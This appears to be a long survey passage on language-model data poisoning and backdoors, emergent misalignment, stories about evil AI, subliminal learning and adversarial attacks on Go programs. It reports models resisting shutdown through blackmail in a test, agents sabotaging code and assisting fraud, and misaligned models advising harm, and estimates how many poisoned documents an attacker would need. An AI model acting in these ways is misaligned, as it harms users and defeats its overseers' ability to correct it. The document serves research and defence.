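In the main experiment, the poison made up 0.1% of the training data, or around 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts, though with only one training run for each. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the largest model wrote the command at least once for 1.4% of requests with the inserted trigger, and in 0.07% of individual attempts. With 250, the attack failed in all five runs, which covered all three model sizes.

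That result shows that 250 documents are not enough for every backdoor. It doesn't directly contradict the finding by Souly and colleagues that 250 are enough, because their documents were about eight times as long, their backdoor only had to make the model output gibberish, and they measured their main result before post-training.

The entry rates estimated by Graf and colleagues give a rough idea of what these amounts would require from someone posting comments:

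| Documents in the training data | What they achieved | Pages with comments to try | Random pages to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | Gibberish before post-training | 6,300 | 190,000 |
| 2,500 | Harmful command for 1.4% of requests (inserted trigger, 32 tries) | 63,000 | 1.9 million |
| 500,000 | Harmful command for 92.7% of requests (natural trigger, 32 tries) | 13 million | 380 million |

These numbers are probably too low, because a comment is shorter than the documents in either experiment and some sites would block it. A large spam operation might manage the number in the second row. The third row would require millions of successful posts about the same odd technical detail, which somebody would probably notice. An attacker could also publish whole websites, but the estimate doesn't cover how many of those a developer would collect.

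It is also unclear whether a model trained on more text would need more of these documents, because Hu and colleagues did not train enough models to settle this. If the effect depends on the documents' share of the data, a model trained on a trillion tokens would need about 5 million of them. If it depends only on their number, as with gibberish, 500,000 would still be enough.

### Are larger models easier to poison?

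The studies conflict on whether larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning. Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor worked better as models got larger, for both triggers and at every stage of post-training. They expect leading models to be at least as vulnerable as the ones they tested. Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of what they had learned from the poisoned data.

Graf and colleagues trained models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters on data that included poisoned text favouring one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault. They measured the share of cases in which a model gave the favoured brand a higher probability than its rival. When the poisoned text made up 0.1% of the data, it raised this share by around 19 percentage points in both the smallest and the largest model. After post-training, the increase fell to 7.4 points in the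 smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. When the poisoned text had no question-and-answer labels, the largest model was slightly less likely to favour the brand than a model trained without the poisoned text.

| Study | Model sizes (parameters) | Effect of a larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 600 million to 7 billion | More likely to repeat private prompts; no clear pattern for other attacks |
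| Souly and colleagues | 600 million to 13 billion | Same number of documents needed for gibberish |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.6 to 4 billion | More likely to write the harmful command |
| Graf and colleagues | 65 million to 1.3 billion | Planted preference fades more in post-training |

The single-try rates also rise with model size, so counting a success after 32 tries doesn't explain the disagreement. Differences in later post-training probably don't explain it either. Graf and colleagues trained their models only on examples, while the other study then trained on preferences and rewards, but those later stages barely changed the backdoor. In that study's largest model, the natural trigger worked for 92.0% of requests after training on examples and 92.7% at the end.

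The amount of training data is a more promising explanation. Hu and colleagues trained all three models on the same 100 billion tokens, whereas developers usually train larger models on more text. The smallest model received about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest only 25. If more clean data per parameter helps a model forget the poison, this difference could make larger models look more vulnerable than they are.

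Some of the paper's extra runs allow a rough check, because the researchers trained each of those models on an amount of text proportional to its size. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the inserted trigger, the success rates in 32 tries were 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. The rate doesn't rise steadily with model size, but each figure comes from a single training run, and runs vary too much for these results to rule out a trend.

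The amount of data doesn't explain the result of the brand experiment, however, because both the clean text and the poison grew with the model. At 0.1% poison, the largest model trained on about 20 times as much poison as the smallest, yet kept less of the effect. If only the number of poisoned examples mattered, it should have kept more.

The type of content planted may matter more. A backdoor responds to a trigger that rarely appears in post-training, so clean examples may not affect it. But a brand preference affects answers to ordinary questions, which chatbots often learn to answer in a balanced way. A larger model might learn to do this better and so lose more of its planted preference. This explanation is hard to square with the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, in which planted preferences survived in models of up to 7 billion parameters, although those experiments used different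 post-training data.

The variety of the poisoned text may matter too. Hu and colleagues used documents on thousands of technical topics, in dozens of styles. Graf and colleagues used only 40 short passages for each pair of brands, so their larger models must have received the same passages thousands of times. A model could memorise those passages without acquiring a lasting preference. A fair test would plant both a backdoor and a preference in the same models, with equally varied text and the same post-training.

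On balance, other evidence suggests larger models are more vulnerable, but it mostly concerns fine-tuning. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an earlier finding that a model with 72 billion parameters learned hidden backdoors much more easily than one with 1.5 billion. A model that learns a backdoor easily may still lose it over months of further training. For now, the safest conclusion is that size alone doesn't protect a model from a simple backdoor. Whether greater size makes the problem worse probably depends on the planted behaviour and how the model is trained.

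### What the experiments leave open

Leading models are far larger than any in the pretraining experiments and train on much more text. Many developers also add a stage between pretraining and post-training, with a higher share of good-quality text. Hu and colleagues say it is unknown how poison would fare in this stage. The clean text might weaken a backdoor. Extra clean pretraining did so in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, but only slowly.

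Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers add harmless backdoors, in different amounts, to their own large training runs and check which ones remain at the end. This would test real products and cost little compared with training a large model just for the experiment.

Researchers know even less about backdoors that do more than trigger a fixed response. The agent backdoor makes a model repeat a memorised command, which security software can look for. A more worrying backdoor would make a coding agent add a subtle security flaw to each project, adapted to that project's code. Each flaw could pass for an ordinary mistake. Hu and colleagues did not test whether planted web text could produce such a backdoor, and *Sleeper Agents* produced insecure code only by fine-tuning the model directly.

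A complex behaviour might need many more planted examples, but it might not if it depends mostly on abilities the model already has. A capable coding model can already recognise security flaws, so the planted text would only have to teach it when to write one. The difference matters a lot for leading models, but the existing experiments don't show which possibility is closer to the truth. They also don't show whether planted text could make a model's general character worse, since all of them aimed at particular responses or preferences.

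### Has anyone done this to a real model?

In all the experiments described here, researchers poisoned their own models, and none of the papers reports a malicious backdoor in a deployed model. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no case of anyone poisoning a training collection taken from the web. They looked for real attacks by searching two image collections for domains that had changed owners and now served different pictures. One domain in the smaller collection fitted this pattern, but its new owner was only showing advertisements. They found nothing malicious in the larger collection, which had images from 5.6 million domains, but they could examine only a few thousand of these domains closely.

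This search, done several years ago, covered one method of attack on image collections, so it could not have found poisoned comments or web pages in a language model's training data. Ordinary tests of a finished model would probably miss a backdoor too. Zhang and colleagues point out that companies that want a chatbot to recommend their products have an obvious reason to try planting preferences. If this worked, the result might look much like the ordinary effect of good publicity.

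## Can harmful text make a model bad in general?

Yes, but researchers have done this reliably only by giving a model extra training concentrated on harmful text, which is very different from giving it free access to the web. Training on a few thousand examples of bad code or bad advice can make a model suggest murder when asked an unrelated question. Web text about villainous AI seems to have a weaker and less consistent effect, although Anthropic blames such text for one well-known case of misconduct by its models.

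### Backdoors and general dispositions

A backdoor leaves most of a model's behaviour unchanged. The agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned wrote the attacker's command when the trigger was present and almost never otherwise. A change in a model's general disposition would show up in many kinds of conversation without a trigger, which is closer to the popular fear of an AI "turning evil" because of what it reads.

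Generally bad behavior would be easier to notice than a backdoor, since ordinary testing could reveal it, but it could also do harm without an attacker to trigger it. Researchers have combined the two by training models that become broadly malicious only when a particular word appears in the user's message.

### Training on insecure code

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known experiment on whether harmful training text can change a model's general behavior. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant replied with code that contained a security flaw, without mentioning it.

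As expected, the model wrote insecure code in response to more than 80% of new coding requests. But its answers on other subjects changed too. When a user said they were bored, it suggested looking through the medicine cabinet for expired drugs that might make them woozy. It advised someone who was fed up with her husband to consider a hitman, and it said that AI should enslave humans.

The researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad misalignment that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. They measured it by asking eight open-ended questions many times and having another model judge the answers. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers before the training. Afterward, it gave them about 20% of the time, and the newer GPT-4.1 did so about 50% of the time. The researchers had selected these questions, so the rates would probably be lower in ordinary conversation. They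 also warn that such tests may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice.

Insecure code alone did not cause the change. The researchers trained other models on the same code but altered the requests so that the user asked for flawed code, for example to teach a security class. Those models did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on secure code. Betley and colleagues suspect that the assistant's apparent intent matters more than the code, because the assistant seems to be sabotaging a trusting user in the original examples but provides what the user asked for in the altered ones.

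The researchers also compared the insecure-code models with models trained to comply with harmful requests. The models trained to comply would help a user do something dangerous but didn't show the same broad misalignment. The insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests, but they also gave harmful advice to people who hadn't asked for anything harmful.

Other researchers have produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions for extreme sports, with misaligned answers in up to 40% of cases. Even training on number sequences can have this effect. Betley and colleagues told a model to be evil, had it continue sequences of numbers, and then trained GPT-4o on the results without the instruction. The sequences often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The trained GPT-4o gave misaligned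 answers too, mostly when the researchers phrased their questions like the training examples.

### How concentrated the training has to be

In the main experiment, all the additional examples were bad. Betley and colleagues report that when a later study by Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad code, emergent misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure. Further training on a fairly small number of good examples reduced it considerably, even when those examples were about a different subject.

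This differs from the gibberish backdoor, which needed about 250 documents regardless of how much clean text surrounded them. Ordinary text rarely contains a backdoor's trigger, but every ordinary helpful answer probably trains a model against a general tendency to do harm. If so, corrupting a model's overall character by publishing web pages would be much harder than planting a backdoor. However, the 75% figure comes from fine-tuning, and the threshold could be different in pretraining.

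Emergent misalignment is a more realistic danger for companies that adapt a finished model to their own purposes. These companies often fine-tune on a narrow set of examples, and could use a bad set by accident or because someone tampered with it. A check for hate speech or dangerous instructions might not flag 6,000 pieces of slightly flawed code.

### Why one bad habit might spread

One explanation is that fine-tuning brings out a character the model learned to portray in pretraining, such as a criminal or a bully. Fine-tuning on sabotaged code could make the model more likely to write such code by making all of its output more like a malicious character's. That may be an easier change than learning one isolated bad habit.

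Researchers have tested this by looking inside models for patterns of activity that correspond to such characters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a group of these patterns in a model with 14 billion parameters. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers in up to 45.4% of cases.

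Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four other models. The most powerful, in Google's Gemma 3 27B, responds to attempts to put an assistant into an "evil" mode. Strengthening it made 62% of the model's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security. The kind of misalignment varied between patterns. One led to grandiose declarations about being worshipped, and another to lectures on how men and women should behave.

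Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that a model applies what it has learned to questions resembling the training examples, rather than switching to a general evil character. To test this, they compared each model's internal activity on 822 questions with its activity on the training examples, before any fine-tuning. The less similar the activity was for a question, the less malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of models and training data.

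They also rewrote the bad material in a different form, such as turning medical advice into computer code, which roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers on average. When they told models to act evil instead of fine-tuning them, similarity to the training examples no longer reliably predicted which questions would get malicious answers.

Both explanations could be partly right. The characters a model learned in pretraining may determine what its bad behaviour looks like, while resemblance to the harmful training examples determines which situations bring it out. A model could then behave well on a standard set of test questions and still be malicious in situations more like those examples.

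Li and colleagues' comparison also covers text that a model reads while in use. Instructing the models to act evil produced answers with an average malice score of 50 out of 100, compared with 28 after fine-tuning on insecure code. Showing them eight examples of evil answers produced a score of 17. So text in the context can make a model behave badly across many subjects, but only while it stays there.

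### Does reading about villains have the same effect?

Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the patterns they had found. The strongest matches were descriptions of villains from fan sites, stories of domination and abuse, and a good deal of sarcastic political commentary. They couldn't check whether the models had trained on these pages, because the developers haven't published their training data.

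They then fine-tuned three models on up to 1,000 of the human-written texts, each presented as the answer to a suitable question. This mostly made the models' answers less coherent. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers about a third of the time. Next they had GPT-4o mini write new questions and answers inspired by the same pages. Models fine-tuned on these gave misaligned answers up to 10.8% of the time, while most answers remained coherent.

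The content of the pages mattered, since questions and answers based on random web pages had a weaker effect. But the text also seems to have to show an assistant behaving badly, or have some other quality typical of AI-written text. The experiment can't separate these possibilities. Betley and colleagues mention one earlier study in which incorrect answers written by people did cause broad misalignment, though again the models also became incoherent.

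Vetter and colleagues suggest that the extra training may attach a character the model has already learned to the role of assistant. On this view, a model learns what poisoners are like from a novel about one, and the damage comes from later examples that train it to answer users as a poisoner would. But a fine-tuning experiment with a finished chatbot can't settle how text about villains affects a model during pretraining. Testing that requires training models from scratch on different data.

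### What if the villain is an AI?

Stories about malicious AIs could be a special case, because a chatbot's instructions usually describe it as an AI. If most AIs in its training data lie and seize power, the chatbot may predict that an AI assistant would do the same, and then do so itself. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. One version received ordinary web text. For another, they removed documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent nonhuman characters as evil, about 9% of the data. The other two received ordinary text plus AI-written documents, about 1% of the total, about AIs in difficult situations. In one version's documents the AIs behaved badly, and in the other's they behaved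 well. The AI-written documents included imitation news articles, research papers and science fiction.

They then asked each model questions in which an AI assistant has to choose between two actions. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own. The researchers drew one set of questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the added documents described similar situations. They drew the other set from a textbook and wrote no documents to match it. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

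| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI made the model choose better on both sets, which is the most direct evidence that ordinary web text has a harmful effect. But the filter removed neutral discussion of AI as well as frightening discussion, so the experiment doesn't show that stories about evil AI caused the effect. The researchers also trained only one model of each kind because of the cost, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

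Adding more stories of bad AI had a surprisingly small effect. It raised the rate by six percentage points on the questions the documents had been written to match, and not at all on the textbook questions. Each question had two options, so a model choosing at random would score 50%, and a score of 51% doesn't suggest an AI intent on doing harm. The documents about good behaviour had a far larger effect, which carried over to the textbook questions.

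All four models then went through the same post-training. The model given extra stories of bad AI now chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that a model with a clearer idea of bad behaviour may be easier to train to avoid it. The model given stories of good AI still did best. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

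Timing also seems to matter. When Tice and colleagues added the stories of bad AI only near the end of training, the stories could cause an increase in misaligned choices that lasted through post-training. Developers usually select the text for this late stage more carefully than the rest, so it is less likely to include a stranger's web page.

An outsider would also struggle to supply this much text. The researchers added around 5 billion tokens to the main stage of pretraining. That equals 100 million blog comments of roughly 50 tokens each, all of which would have to get past the developer's filters. If stories about AI are a danger, it is mainly because so many people already write them, hardly any of whom are trying to corrupt a model.

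### What a multiple-choice answer can show

The questions measure which action a model predicts is more likely for an AI assistant. This is reasonable to measure because a language model acts by predicting text, and its predictions about assistants may influence how it acts as one. Using thousands of questions and reversing the order of the options also makes fairly small shifts detectable.

But choosing an option is much easier than carrying it out. To make its successor loyal to itself, an agent would have to notice the opportunity without seeing it listed, make a plan and follow it through many steps. Tice and colleagues say that their models were not capable enough for tests of this kind, and that their results reflect "propensities rather than execution". The questions also spell out the bad option, so a model might recognise and avoid it there, yet do something similar during a task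 where the choice is less obvious.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a March 2026 attempt to repeat the experiment with a more capable model, similar in size to o4-mini. (Midtraining is the stage between pretraining and post-training.) OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AI, a second on the same number about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. It then trained all three to reason about mathematics, code and other problems, but left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide any difference between them.

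On the multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than in the original study. In more realistic conversations, the model trained on stories of good AI and the one trained on stories of bad AI behaved about equally well on most tests, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on stories of bad AI did better than the one trained on stories of good AI. When the models worked as agents, they did not differ significantly overall.

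OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make the model more familiar with AI misconduct, which helps it learn good behaviour later. It also notes that the models may have become better at recognising tests. Whatever the reason, the result casts doubt on whether stories of bad AI have much lasting influence on how a capable agent behaves. But OpenAI added the documents at only one stage and used about 340 million tokens of each kind, so larger amounts or earlier exposure could still matter.

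### Anthropic's explanation for blackmail

Developers have also traced misconduct in their own models back to web text. In the most prominent example, a test from 2025, an agent reads a fictional company's email and learns that the company is about to shut it down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and models from several other companies sometimes threatened to reveal the affair. Fortune (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that they deliberately limited the models to a choice between failure and harm, whereas a real agent would usually have better alternatives.

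In May 2026, Anthropic said it believed the original source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil ..." (Euronews, 2026). The company's technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), is more complicated. It concludes that the behaviour was largely due to post-training failing to correct something the model had already learned, rather than accidentally encouraging it. Almost all of the safety training had consisted of conversations with users, without any tools. When the model was acting as an agent in a dramatic situation, it seems to have treated the situation as the beginning of a story and behaved like the AIs it knew from pretraining, most likely from science fiction.

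There is some good evidence that harmful text can make a model bad in general. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if its safety training applied mainly to a character called Claude. Further safety training reduced the misconduct, which one would not expect if post-training had caused it. Anthropic also reduced the rate of blackmail in experiments from 65% to 19% by training on documents about its constitution for Claude, together with stories of admirable AIs. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations.

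The weak point in Anthropic's explanation is the step from a gap in safety training to science fiction as the source of the blackmail. Stories about good AI could reduce blackmail even if stories about bad AI hadn't caused it, because they might simply give the model a clearer example to follow. Kutasov and colleagues did not train a version of Claude without the science fiction, which would have been a far more direct test. People also blackmail each other in novels and news reports, so a model could have learned the idea from text that has nothing to do with AI. Anthropic's explanation remains a hypothesis, though it is plausible and the results from Tice and colleagues give it some support.

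The experiments show that documents can affect how a capable model behaves as an agent, which OpenAI did not find. The two companies used different documents. Anthropic's documents explained the reasons for good behaviour at length and described the specific character the company wanted. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models received identical fine-tuning but ended up with different values because they had first been trained on different documents about their intended character. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) calls the evidence mixed on whether such effects survive later training.

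Good stories don't protect a model from everything. Tice and colleagues found that their stories did not prevent emergent misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar failure in a 70-billion-parameter model that became misaligned by learning to game its rewards.

Anthropic says that its later models never blackmail anyone in this test. But *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes newer misconduct by agents from leading developers, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Correcting the blackmail has not removed other misconduct, and nobody has shown that the newer behaviors come from stories.

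### Traits hidden in harmless-looking text

In all the cases so far, a person could read the training text and see that it described something bad. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) found that a model can pick up another model's traits from text that seems unrelated to those traits. They call this subliminal learning.

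In the simplest version, the researchers told a "teacher" model to prefer owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any output containing anything except numbers and punctuation, then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

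Misalignment can pass from one model to another in the same way. The researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code and then had it generate numbers. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. A student model trained on the rest gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times as often as students of teachers that weren't misaligned. They repeated this with written solutions to school mathematics problems, keeping only correct ones with no sign of misalignment. That student gave misaligned answers, some endorsing the elimination of humanity, about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the controls.

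This works because a model uses the same weights for everything. Changing them to imitate the teacher's numbers also tends to move them towards the teacher's other habits. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this mathematically. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical weights, and one small training step changes the teacher's weights by Δ_T. The student then takes a small step Δ_S towards imitating the teacher's output on any material at all. The theorem says that

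Δ_S · Δ_T ≥ 0

In other words, the student's step never points away from the teacher's. Unless the two steps are at right angles, the student also gets slightly better at whatever the teacher's training step was meant to improve. The theorem doesn't cover how much better the student gets, or what happens after many steps.

In the experiments, students generally picked up traits only from teachers built on the same underlying model. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could influence each other, but they reportedly started from the same weights. The student also has to train on the text. Just putting the numbers in a model's context didn't change its preferences, so an agent would not pick up a trait this way by reading a web page.

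Subliminal learning may be more fragile than it first appeared. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied it in models with public weights in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that saves computation by training a small set of added numbers and leaving the original weights unchanged. Subliminal learning was strongest when this set was medium-sized, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights in the usual way.

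The effect also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. One student named wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it named them in up to 50% when these instructions were the same as in training, but only 13% when the researchers removed them. Nief and colleagues tested mainly animal preferences, though. They also couldn't check whether the strongest results, which came from OpenAI's models, have the same explanation, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Their findings don't contradict the theorem, because a push in the teacher's direction can be too weak to have a visible effect.

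### A web full of AI-written text

Subliminal learning is unlikely to let one bad model corrupt all later ones, even though language models write more and more of the text on the web, because it requires a shared starting point. Developers normally begin pretraining a new model with random weights, which differ from those of the models whose output is on the web. That output also comes from many different models and is mixed with human writing. Finally, pretraining changes all of the weights, and Nief and colleagues saw no effect in that kind of training.

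The conditions are much easier to meet when developers build on an existing model. Thousands of people fine-tune the same few open models, often on data that another model generated. An attacker could corrupt a copy of a popular open model, use it to generate correct, innocent-looking mathematics solutions, and publish them as a training set. Anyone who fine-tuned the same open model on these solutions might end up with a misaligned model, and reading the solutions would not reveal the problem. Cloud and colleagues warn that an attacker could also try this by planting text on the web for developers to collect, but the attacker would then have less control over which models trained on it and how much other text was mixed in.

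Companies could also do this to their own models by accident. They often have a model attempt many problems, then train it or its successor on the successful attempts. If the model was misaligned at the time, the successor might inherit the misalignment even if all the answers were correct. Cloud and colleagues therefore recommend tracking which model produced each piece of training data, since inspecting the text may not be enough.

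AI-written text can also influence a model through its content. Language models can produce stories about sinister AIs, or about kind ones, far faster than people can. Tice and colleagues used several models to write almost 15 million documents for their experiment. A new model could learn from such documents regardless of its starting weights, but a developer can read a sample and decide whether to keep the documents.

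## Would a more capable AI be harder to corrupt?

Any given attack would probably succeed less often against a more capable AI, but ability doesn't make a system immune. Go programs far stronger than any human have lost to opponents that amateurs can beat, and attempts to repair the programs have only partly worked. A more capable AI can also do more damage when an attack succeeds.

### Why an AI might protect its goals

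The main theoretical argument predates today's language models. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their goals from modification. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a robot whose goal is to play chess. If someone tried to make it value checkers too, the robot would resist, because it would judge the change by its current goals, and the change would lead it to play less chess.

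Bostrom (2012) makes much the same argument in *The Superintelligent Will*. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. This applies only to final goals, which the agent pursues for their own sake. An intelligent agent would routinely change its subgoals, the steps towards its final goals, as it learned more.

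It takes several premises to get from here to the comforting conclusion that a more capable AI would be safer from corruption:

1. The AI has settled final goals.
2. Corrupting the AI would mean changing those goals.
3. Greater ability makes the AI better at spotting deception and securing its computers.
4. The goals it protects are good ones.

Each of these is doubtful for at least some of the attacks that AI systems face.

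### Does the AI have settled goals to protect?

Today's language models only loosely resemble agents with settled goals, since an instruction to act evil can change their behavior until someone removes it. Future systems may be more consistent, particularly if developers train them to pursue long projects, so this objection is weaker if the argument is a prediction about those systems.

Even an agent with settled goals might agree to change them. Bostrom lists several possible reasons, such as making itself a more trustworthy partner or freeing the resources used to store a goal it will hardly ever need. Self-Aware Systems suggests that a very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products. These are exceptions to the general tendency to preserve goals, but many people who plant instructions on web pages are trying to achieve something close to the last one.

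Poisoned training data is a different problem because it can affect a model before the model has settled goals to defend. At the start of pretraining, a model has no preferences that could lead it to reject a poisoned document, and it can't choose which documents to learn from. If the poison affects the goals that eventually form, the finished system would have the same reason to protect those goals as any others, so its ability to defend itself would help the attacker.

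Bostrom's other main thesis makes this more worrying. He argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If he is right, understanding that a stranger had planted a goal wouldn't by itself make a system discard it. The experiments on model size don't settle whether larger models are harder to poison in the first place.

### An attacker may not need to change the goals

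An assistant whose only goal is to do what its user wants might obey the email that falsely claims the user wants invoices forwarded to a certain address. The assistant would then have a false belief about what the user wants and would change a subgoal to match, but its original goal would stay the same.

A model may not treat a planted instruction as an attack on its goals, because it was trained to follow instructions. A loyal employee can make the same mistake with a forged memo from the boss, since loyalty doesn't help them notice the forgery and may make them quicker to act on it. Most of the hijackings described earlier work this way, so the goal-preservation argument barely applies to them.

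More capable models are probably better at judging who wrote an instruction and what the user would think of it, which would help them resist corruption. Leading models resist planted instructions much more often than their predecessors did, but their developers have also trained them against such attacks, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from general ability. Recognising an attack also doesn't guarantee that a model will resist it, since models occasionally flag a planted instruction and follow it anyway.

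A more capable AI could also help secure the computers it runs on, for example by finding flaws in their software before criminals do. But its developer would have to give it that job and the necessary access. Attackers can use capable models too, and they need to find only one flaw that the defenders have missed. Both sides can also use AI to find attacks that rely on planted text, and developers already do this to discover ones that people might not think of. Progress in AI helps both sides, so the relevant comparison is between the AI and whatever its attackers are using at the time.

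### How amateurs' tricks beat superhuman Go programs

The board game Go provides some of the best evidence on whether being highly skilled makes an AI resistant to attack. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and try to surround territory. A player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling all the empty points next to it.

KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. It learned mainly by playing millions of games against itself. One might expect this training to make it hard to exploit, because any weakness would give its opponent a way to win.

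Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) by training a program solely to beat the Go AI KataGo. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned from the results. It could see which moves KataGo's network would favour in any position, but not the network's weights.

The attacker first found a trick that worked when KataGo played without search. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the attacker lured KataGo into passing while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. The attacker won 99.9% of games this way, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then blocked the trick with a simple rule about when KataGo could pass, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games in a new test.

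An attacker trained against the repaired program found a more serious weakness. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

Letting KataGo examine more positions before each move made the ring attack less effective but did not stop it. When the original KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players, the attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour even on a powerful home computer, the attack still won 72% of 50 games.

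The attacker was so bad at Go that it lost to human amateurs. It succeeded only by exploiting a weakness that ordinary opponents didn't. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring attack from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server unconnected to the research team. He won even after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would normally make a professional almost certain to beat anyone.

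### Attempts to repair the programs

KataGo's developer began training it on ring positions in December 2022. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo examined only 32 positions per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against the same version of KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move. The attacker still used a ring, in a slightly different way.

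In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other repairs. In one, they trained KataGo for nine rounds against an attacker that learned new attacks between rounds. In the other, they built a new program around a vision transformer, a kind of network that processes the board differently, in case KataGo's design caused the weakness. The table shows how often newly trained or retrained ring attackers won.

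| Program | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before repairs | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022, before repairs | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

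The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' plain-language account. The rates don't form a simple trend, because the attackers differed in how much training they received. But they show that each repair left a weakness that a trained attacker could find.

The repaired programs did well against attacks they had already seen. After nine rounds of training, KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the earlier attackers. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power spent on KataGo, beat it 81% of the time when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. The attacker's win rate fell to 4% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions, so the training had at least made attacks that use little computing power less reliable.

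The researchers also found an unrelated weakness. They trained an attacker that got the December 2023 version to give away two stones for nothing, in a position where a rule against repetition stopped it from recovering. This "gift attack" won 91% of games when that version searched 512 positions per move, but was less effective when it searched more.

A human who has learned to defend against one ring can usually defend against a slightly different one, but KataGo's training apparently didn't give it this general understanding. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is part of the reason, since a program that only plays copies of itself may never explore positions that neither copy would choose. Rings are rare in normal games, so KataGo had little opportunity to learn about them.

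A mixed design may resist attacks better. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined the usual network with parts of a transformer, which are better at relating distant areas of the board. On 24 games from the earlier ring attacker, this reduced the estimated probability of a successful attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. However, an attacker trained against the new network might well find positions that those games don't include.

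KataGo has since gained stronger networks based on transformers, according to *Transformers are here*, an announcement by the Go analysis service AI Sensei. It describes better analysis and fewer mistakes in complicated fights, but gives no results against ring attacks. Given the vision transformer's 78% loss rate, the switch to transformers alone is weak evidence that the problem is gone.

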